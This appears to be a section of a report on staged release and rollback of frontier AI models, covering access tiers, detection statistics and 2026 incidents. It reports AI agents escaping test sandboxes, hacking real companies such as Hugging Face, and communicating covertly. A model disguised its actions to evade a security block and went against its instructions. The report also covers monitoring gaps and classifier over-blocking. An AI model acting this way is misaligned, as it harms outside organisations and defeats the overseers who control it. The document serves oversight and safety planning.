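| Vetting | Organisations that have proved who they are and signed terms | Paying customers, then anyone with an account |
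| Length of conversation | A few exchanges | Hours or days |
| Subjects | One harmless subject, or everything except the dangerous ones | Dangerous subjects, for vetted professionals |
| Tools | Reading files | Changing copies, then originals |
| Internet | Saved copies of web pages | Reading live pages, then sending data |
| Memory | None | Notes that the user can read and delete |
| Fine-tuning | None | Vetted customers, then others |

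A developer should begin with access that it can watch and withdraw, such as short conversations with a small group. Each conversation leaves a transcript, and a bad answer usually does nothing until somebody acts on it. The developer should add tools next, starting with those whose effects it can reverse. Internet access should come later, because the developer can restore a damaged file from a backup but cannot take back a message the model has sent to someone else's server.

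Memory makes faults harder to trace, since a conversation three weeks earlier may have caused a bad answer. Developers should add it only after reviewers know how the model behaves within a single session. Fine-tuning should come last because users can use it to remove the safeguards that all the earlier steps relied on.

Who should get access first depends on the danger. A developer worried about misuse should start with organisations whose identity it has checked. If it is more worried that the model will mislead or upset people, it needs a varied group of ordinary users, for whom vetted experts are a poor substitute. A developer worried about both can run two small groups side by side.

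A developer can also let customers benefit from a model's abilities without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, because they can try to steer it. A security product can instead run the model in the background and return only a list of suggested patches, so the customer cannot ask for an attack. This works best for narrow jobs with predictable output. The developer still has to check that customers scan only their own code, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software is useful to an attacker.

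### Two early limits on conversation

Google and Microsoft both restricted conversations when they first let the public talk to their chatbots. In August 2022 Google began admitting small groups of Americans to AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its language model LaMDA. The app offered three demonstrations instead of a general chatbot. One described an imaginary place, one broke a goal into smaller tasks, and one talked only about dogs, to test whether the model stayed on topic. The restriction kept the risk low, but conversations about dogs reveal little about how a model handles medical questions.

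Microsoft set limits on conversations with its Bing search chatbot after launching it. The company opened the chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023, and within days it had insulted some users or told them it loved them during long conversations. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead to replies in an unsuitable tone. On 17 February it capped conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Four days later it raised the caps to six and 60, and by June they had reached 30 and 300.

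The caps were a good emergency measure because the fault depended on conversation length. But while nobody can go past five exchanges, the developer can't learn how the system behaves in longer conversations. Raising the cap gradually solves this, and a developer can learn faster by raising it for a small share of users first.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's ladder for its Mythos models had more steps and is better documented.

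| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, to Mythos Preview | Defensive cybersecurity only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Each had to meet security requirements first |
| 9 June | Everyone, to Fable 5; existing partners, to Mythos 5 | Fable 5 diverts requests on dangerous subjects to a weaker model |
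| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, to the results of Mythos 5 scans | They cannot prompt the model |
| 1 September | Everyone, to Fable 5.1; vetted partners, to Mythos 5.1 | The same split as in June |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply, to Mythos 5.1 and other models | Three tiers of permission |
| November | Everyone, to Fable 5.2; vetted organisations, to Mythos 5.2 | Fable blocks fewer requests |

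The first step mainly let other people prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme of that name, in which companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the next group, which came from more than 15 countries and included industries largely missing from the first, such as power, water and healthcare. The company chose organisations where an attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

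The split on 9 June opened the model to everyone but kept some subjects closed. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The system card (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth subject, work that would accelerate frontier AI development. Anthropic's apps send requests on these subjects to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Developers who connect to Fable directly receive a refusal unless they choose the same fallback.

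Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could launch sooner, and estimated that they would interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. Diverting a request is gentler than refusing it, which makes it easier to start with broad restrictions. The company then narrowed the restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, with a larger drop for cybersecurity than for biology. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust.

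The company also treated the dangerous subjects separately. It planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. A single category of "trusted user" would have given people access they didn't need, such as help with hacking for a virologist.

Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their Mythos-class traffic for 30 days in exchange for access. Some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless, and a developer that deletes each request immediately cannot detect these attacks. The condition is a burden for companies with confidential data. Anthropic has since planned a system that monitors the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

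By October the ladder for cybersecurity had three levels, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened to applicants. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes them:

- Defense Access covers analysing malware, investigating incidents and confirming vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.
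- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Reviews may take a few weeks, individual researchers cannot apply, and blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware remain.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

To check that the access levels differed in practice, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The four successes under Defense Access are worth investigating, because that level is not meant to cover simulated attacks.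 Any developer with access tiers should run a similar test, because the tiers depend on software to enforce them.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI went through the equivalent steps faster. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level and planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began giving Astra to selected organisations and promised access "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and developers using its API.

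The version for those users refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so its staged release, like Anthropic's, ends with two levels of access. Refusing these requests probably did more to limit misuse than giving one group of customers access first, because a head start of a few days gives defenders little time to repair anything.

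Google opened access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, starting with members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders who get early access. Partners may give the model only to approved teams and may not share or resell access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google named the groups that would get access next but gave no date. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would widen once the company was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

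The wider release came after two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that developers and businesses got access through Google's paid services, while people with free accounts still had none. Payment is a weak form of vetting. It attaches a bank card to each account and makes mass misuse more expensive, but a serious attacker would willingly pay for a subscription. The cheaper of the two costs only $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

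Google was right to announce a condition and leave the date open. But "robust enough" could mean anything from passing every test to managers feeling confident, and neither Digital Trends nor Engadget reports a result that justified the step.

### A ladder with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one conversation out of 100,000, and each user holds ten conversations a day. The detection formula gives the chance of seeing the fault within a week.

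| Users | Conversations in a week | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,000 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 700,000 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 3.5 million | 35 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 million | 350 million | 3,500 | Nearly 100% |

With 1,000 users, a model with this fault has about a 50% chance of getting through the week without showing it. The developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. It can get them from 1,000 users in 30 days or from 10,000 users in three.

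More users also make a fault easier to understand. Reviewers can learn little from one strange transcript, but 35 may show that the fault nearly always follows a pasted spreadsheet. However, cases accumulate until the developer closes access. If the developer takes two days to react, a fault that causes ten cases among 50,000 users will cause 1,000 among five million.

This gives a way to set the size of each step. After n clean conversations, the fault rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next group holds m conversations during the reaction time, it could therefore experience up to 3m/n cases. A developer willing to accept K cases should keep m below:

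Kn/3

Suppose n is 70,000 after a clean week with 1,000 users, and the reaction time is two days. For a fault that is unpleasant but harmless, the developer might accept 30 cases. Then m can be 700,000, which is two days of conversation for 35,000 users. For a fault that could cost somebody money, it might accept only three cases, which limits the next group to 3,500 users. If it repeats these ratios every week, it can reach five million users after three weeks under the limit for the harmless fault and after seven under the stricter limit.

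A developer that reacts faster can open access in bigger steps. If it cut its reaction time from two days to four hours, the group could be 42,000 people instead of 3,500. Spending on monitoring therefore also allows an earlier launch. But if reviewers notice only half of the faults, the next group should be half as large.

The developer cannot accept even one case of some harms, such as real help with a biological weapon. For these harms K is zero and the formula allows no next step, so the developer cannot use its customers to search for such faults. It has to block the subject before it admits anyone, and test the block with people it trusts.

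A clean record in conversation is weak evidence that a system will be safe with tools, so cases need to be counted separately for each new permission. The plan below accepts three cases per step and first opens tools to 1,000 users, even though conversation has already reached 15,000.

| Days | Users with conversation | Users who also have file tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1,000 | None |
| 8–16 | 3,500 | None |
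| 17–23 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 24–30 | 50,000 | 3,500 |

The second step lasts nine days because 3,500 users need that long to reach 300,000 conversations. All these lengths are minimums.

### Who may stop and who may widen

The developer should write its stop rule before the first user arrives. For a severe fault, one confirmed case should stop new admissions. For a common but mild fault, the rule should set a threshold number of cases. Suppose the developer would tolerate a certain rude answer in one conversation out of a million. With 50,000 users averaging ten conversations a day, it should expect 3.5 cases a week, and chance alone would produce eight or more in only about 3% of weeks. It can therefore set the threshold at eight cases in a week. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the eighth case will arrive after about a day and a half, and the developer can stop admissions then without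 waiting for the end of the week.

Stopping a release should be easier than widening it. Anyone on duty should be able to halt admissions without asking permission, because a mistaken halt delays the release by only a few hours. Widening should require the clearance team's recommendation and the decision-maker's signature. The next step should never open automatically when the minimum waiting period ends. Sales staff can ask for a wider release but should not be able to order one.

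Whoever signs off on access to a new model also decides who benefits from it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that access to models has become a competitive advantage among security companies. A developer should therefore publish its criteria for granting access and exclude anyone negotiating a contract with an applicant from the decision on that applicant.

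### How ladders go wrong

Early partners often differ from later users. Anthropic's terms limited Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so two months of work by its partners could reveal almost nothing about how the model talks to a distressed teenager. Before the June launch, Anthropic found through its own tests that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, a problem its security partners could not have caught. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the instructions in its chat app. Some business customers also tried Fable 5 early, but they mostly tested it on work such as software and finance.

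The public also got a different model from the one the partners had used. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview on the same day Fable 5 became public, and Anthropic's tests found Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively, but the partners had used its predecessor. If the model changes between steps, the developer should return the new version to a small group for at least a few days.

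Another error is to end a stage on a date chosen for marketing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. Its written statements were only a week apart. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for general access, and on 9 June it declared them robust enough. The classifiers may well have been nearly finished, and they had been tested substantially. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic released the model because the safeguards passed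 that week or because the launch date arrived. The US government suspended both models three days later over a reported jailbreak.

OpenAI's timetable for Astra raises the same doubt, because the company announced the second group of users together with the first. It could still have halted the release if the first organisations had reported something alarming, but that would have meant breaking a public promise. A few days is also too short for most of those organisations to finish a long project with the model.

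Some stages have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions until 22 June, then remove it until the company had enough computing capacity. Rationing a product this way does no harm, provided nobody later counts the two weeks of subscription access as a safety check.

Developers often open several permissions together and then can't tell which one caused a fault. If a model gains tools, memory and internet access on the same day and then starts leaking private data, the cause could be any of the three or a combination. Opening permissions one at a time makes the cause easier to find, but it is slow and could miss a fault that needs two permissions at once.

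A developer can open two permissions at once and still trace a fault if it divides the users at random. Suppose it splits 50,000 people into four equal groups, which get tools, memory, both or neither. Each group has 875,000 conversations a week. If memory causes a fault in one conversation in 100,000, about nine cases will appear in each of the two groups with memory and none in the others. If the fault occurs only with both permissions, all the cases will appear in one group, and the developer can withdraw that combination without changing the other groups' access.

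## Faults during testing and after clearance, and when to go back a stage

A model can do harm before the first stage opens if the test environment is less isolated than the developer believes. It can also show a serious fault after the clearance team has approved it, as Mythos Preview did in monitored use. A release plan therefore needs a check on the test environment and a way to withdraw access.

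### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents in training runs for new research models began leaving messages for one another and found a way onto the internet. In many of those runs, OpenAI had not allowed them to do either. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were online again.

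From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. One research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July. Its investigators linked the alert to the intrusion the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI also had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

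The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

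The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it saw signs that the exercise involved real companies.

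Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later, harsher assessment, it acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity", and it added a test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution.

Other developers had similar trouble. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had entered another company's systems while Irregular was testing it, and Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

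### Clearing the test environment

Hacking tests are an unusually dangerous part of a checkout. To find out what the model can do, the developer leaves out many of the safeguards that protect the public version, so the test environment has to make up for them. OpenAI later found in a new test that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

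Internet access needs limits even when testers grant it deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had permission to go online and took a series of unauthorised actions there.

A developer should therefore clear the environment before the hold begins, and record that decision as it would any other clearance. The incidents suggest what to check:

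- **Routes out.** Somebody has to try them, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet. OpenAI later sent teams of agents to attack the few services that still connected its training environment to the outside. They found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.
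- **Monitoring.** It should be running, with someone on call, before the first test starts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work under watch.
- **Instructions.** The model needs a true account of which systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks this alone would probably have kept Claude off the internet.
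- **Impossible tasks.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A model should be able to report that it is stuck and stop.
- **Stronger models.** OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped. The environment needs a fresh clearance whenever a more capable model arrives.

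While cybersecurity tests are suspended for safety reasons, the clearance team learns nothing new about a model's hacking ability, so the team's hold on the model should continue even if the planned time runs out. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that after the three incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

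### A model withdrawn from staff

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff in 2026 had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also caused trouble.

In one incident, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it instead followed the public rules of the exercise, which asked for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another incident, security software blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the block. The model explained this openly in its comments to the user.

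OpenAI concluded that software which approves or blocks single actions was not enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can produce a result nobody would approve. Its new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient, but the user is the person who most wants the task finished, so somebody else should decide when the alert is serious.

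OpenAI also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and trained it to remember them better. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was an attempt, without good reason, to access other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but it is hard to dismiss in a model withdrawn for overstepping its limits. OpenAI still restored limited access, and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

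It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The improved monitoring had protected one model's internal use, but the hacking tests ran without the chain-of-thought monitors that could have caught the agents. After any withdrawal, a developer should ask where else the same fault could appear.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press.

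The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

OpenAI has resumed training with its agents offline, practising on stored copies of web pages. It will keep them offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

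It was sensible to reopen by removing the permission that had failed and letting the other work continue, but the evidence for reopening was weaker than it could have been. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a harder route might still exist. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, too late for the public to question it.

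### Anthropic's hold on new models

A developer can also pause new releases without withdrawing existing models. Scripps News reported that in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Customers kept the models they already had, which makes a pause like this much easier to impose than a withdrawal.

Anthropic had kept updating Mythos and Fable in the preceding months, and it released version 5.2 of both in November. A hold that covers new models but exempts updates depends on how the developer distinguishes the two. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was an update. A developer should therefore decide what counts as an update by comparing the new version's behaviour with the old one's, not by how little the version number changed.

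### A procedure for going back

Going back a stage can mean restoring an earlier version, removing a permission or shrinking the group of users. As with the stop rule, the developer should choose the signals and thresholds before launch. The thresholds below are examples.

| Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts on a system outside its permitted scope | One confirmed case | Stop the run and cut off that model's tools everywhere |
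| An outsider reports an attack that may have come from the developer's network | One credible report | Pause runs that could be responsible and search the logs |
| Monitoring fails or loses records | A gap of ten minutes | Pause agentic use until monitoring works again |
| Users receive the same kind of harmful answer | The weekly number set before launch | Restore the previous version |
| A competitor discloses a serious incident | One disclosure | Search old test records for the same fault |

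OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lets automated monitoring, employees or users flag an incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In the July incidents, warnings also came from the victims and from a rival's bad news. All these warnings should go into one log, and whoever approves a restart must read it. With such a log, OpenAI's managers might have known in July what one of their teams had seen in May.

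OpenAI's rule of August 2026 is a useful model for handling alerts at night. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's own account, people have to order the pause, although Fortune (2026) called it automatic. The rule rightly makes stopping the default, so an engineer who cannot work out what an alert means at night should stop the run.

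Harm can still occur within an hour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. For the most serious alerts, software should pause the run immediately and leave people to decide whether to resume it. OpenAI says it is working towards this. A false alarm would waste some computing time, but that is acceptable when the danger is this serious.

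**What users are told.** The developer should first contact anyone the model has harmed, then tell users which version or permission it has withdrawn, what still works, whether to check past results, and when to expect more news. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, it specified that it was not pausing all research, training or customer-facing products. Without such a statement, customers may think their service is about to stop. The developer should also tell users before it restores the version or permission.

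Users also need a model to fall back on. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, and the American order against Fable 5 left Anthropic no time to prepare its customers. Before launch, a team can rehearse switching to an earlier model and measure how long it takes.

Before reopening a stage, the developer needs to explain why the model misbehaved, change the model or its safeguards, and replay the original situation. Repairing the fault that let the model out is not enough. OpenAI did that in early July, but the agents still tended to look for a way round restrictions, and they soon found another.

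One successful replay is weak evidence that a repair works, because a model may not repeat its bad behaviour every time. If it misbehaves in one replay out of five, fifty replays give the monitor about ten chances to catch it. Even if the monitor catches all ten, the developer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of such cases. The developer also needs to test the repair on fresh tasks, since engineers may have fitted it to the old ones.

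Someone outside the project should approve the model's return, preferably after an outside evaluator has checked the repairs. The model should first return to a small group with few permissions, and both should then widen again. Work can resume in parts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI examined its suspended workloads one at a time and prioritized safety and alignment research.

### What going back cannot undo

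A developer cannot recall published weights, which was the reason Sam Altman gave in July 2025 for postponing an open model indefinitely.

Outputs also spread. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its long-running model had made against instructions, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, so this did no obvious harm, but a working cyberattack would have spread in the same way.

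Switching off a model does not reverse what it has done. During the Hugging Face incident, agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and anyone who saw it there may have kept a copy. If an agent has taken an organisation's passwords, the organisation must replace them itself, which it can do only if it knows about the theft. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It could identify affected organisations only where it had kept records of the agents' actions, so a developer should preserve those records before it shuts anything down.

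## What waiting costs and who bears it

When a developer holds back or withdraws a model, somebody goes without a tool they could have used. The developer loses sales and time, but users, the people who defend computer systems, and sometimes the general public are also worse off.

### How to count it

| Who pays | What they lose | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sales that the new model would have added, and part of its lead | Growth in sales after the launch; the date a rival's model catches up |
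| Users | The difference between the new model and the best one they already have | Time saved, or the extra price people pay once they can choose |
| Defenders | Part of their head start over attackers | Days between their first access and the first comparable model that attackers can use |
| The public | Safety, if a less careful rival fills the gap | Only a rough estimate is possible, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |

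Users usually lose less from a delay than it first appears, because they keep the model they already have. Suppose three million people would each save ten more minutes a week with a new model than with the old one (these numbers are invented). They would then lose 500,000 hours for each week of delay, worth $15 million at $30 an hour. They would keep the value they already get from AI, which may be far greater.

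For defenders, the timing matters more than the number of hours. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic draft that promised organisations "a head start" in strengthening their code before a wave of AI-driven attacks. The first partners got Mythos Preview by 7 April. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The first partners therefore had a head start of about six months, the organisations that joined on 2 June had about four, and the security teams that could first apply on 6 October had almost none.

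A withdrawal can be more disruptive than a delay, because people have already started to rely on the model. When the American export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, the security consultant Camille Stewart Gloster said it would cut short an early period for experiments in cyber defence. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that defenders fell further behind every day. Neither estimates the size of the loss. Mowshowitz also quotes Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read the Amazon report behind the order and thought its method should never have triggered an export control. If she is right, the order harmed users and defenders for almost no gain in safety.

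### Two early delays at Anthropic

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME wrote that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. TIME's estimate is hard to check, because a company of 50 people might not have coped with demand like ChatGPT's. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

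His doubt is reasonable. Anthropic got more time to test its own model, but the larger aim depended on other companies also waiting, and they had not promised to.

The second delay was much shorter. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, senior safety staff warned Amodei on Slack that the model might help people create biological weapons. Amodei, who was also closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Amodei called the delay "painful".

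Public figures allow a rough estimate of how painful it was. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. At the March rate, the company took in about $27 million a week, most of which it would have earned from its older models anyway. The larger danger was that all its later growth would arrive a week late. In that case the loss by July would be the increase in annual revenue multiplied by one week:

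($4.5 billion − $1.4 billion) ÷ 52 ≈ $60 million

The $60 million estimate for the period is high because it credits the new model with all of the growth, yet it is only about a thousandth of the company's valuation. The tests found no reason to withhold the model, but nobody knew that beforehand, and $60 million is a modest price for checking whether a product helps people make biological weapons.

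### What did holding Mythos cost?

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a Mythos-class model, Fable 5. Amodei wrote in October that by waiting, the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was replying on X to a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed the wait among nine commercially costly decisions, so he had an obvious interest in making the sacrifice look large.

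Mythos Preview's lead is disputed. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled several tests of hacking ability and put the model about 0.75 months ahead of the general trend, though it calls the calculation a sanity check, not a formal analysis. The research group Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, launched in April, performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks.

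The writer Ramez Naam made a broader comparison across many kinds of benchmark and found Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz accepts it in *Claude Mythos #3* but points out that earlier Claude models did relatively badly on the same index, so even a narrow lead was a large improvement for Anthropic.

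The outside evidence therefore fits a lead of weeks better than one of several months, at least in hacking. With a smaller lead, Anthropic would have lost less by holding the model back, but the hold would also have been less useful, because attackers might soon have had something comparable. A rival's equal benchmark score does not prove that attackers had an equal tool, though, because benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a public model with good safeguards may refuse to do it.

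Anthropic gave up sales and publicity during the 105-day hold, but it still got some of the benefit because its own staff could use the model in their work throughout.

### The six weeks before pretraining

The November 2026 delay comes earlier in a model's development. Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and it is nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead.

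That figure is a maximum. Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The loss also depends on the rival. OpenAI paused its own training that autumn and abandoned a release, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to it. Google kept going and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

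Anthropic says it is using the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving model capabilities to working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are making the same move. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and is replacing some outside software with its own.

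Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, a figure that Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* repeats. The figure is little evidence of what the six-week delay achieved, because some of the fixes may have come earlier. When Amodei published it on 30 November, the delay had lasted a month at most, and Fortune had reported in September that about 150 product engineers had been working on security since April. The count also doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were.

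Sceptics suspect that the delay did Anthropic very little harm. Tech Trenches points out that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so paying customers got new products as usual. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. But another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought that moving so many researchers off capability work did harm beyond the delay itself.

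Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV. This is poor evidence for either side because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches concedes, and investors had already read about a delay of "more than a month" in the October prospectus.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. This separate decision, from the same essay, probably has a clearer effect on revenue. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly", but he gives no amount. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the old training schedule and the sales it expected from the postponed models.

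### Competition and the pledge to pause

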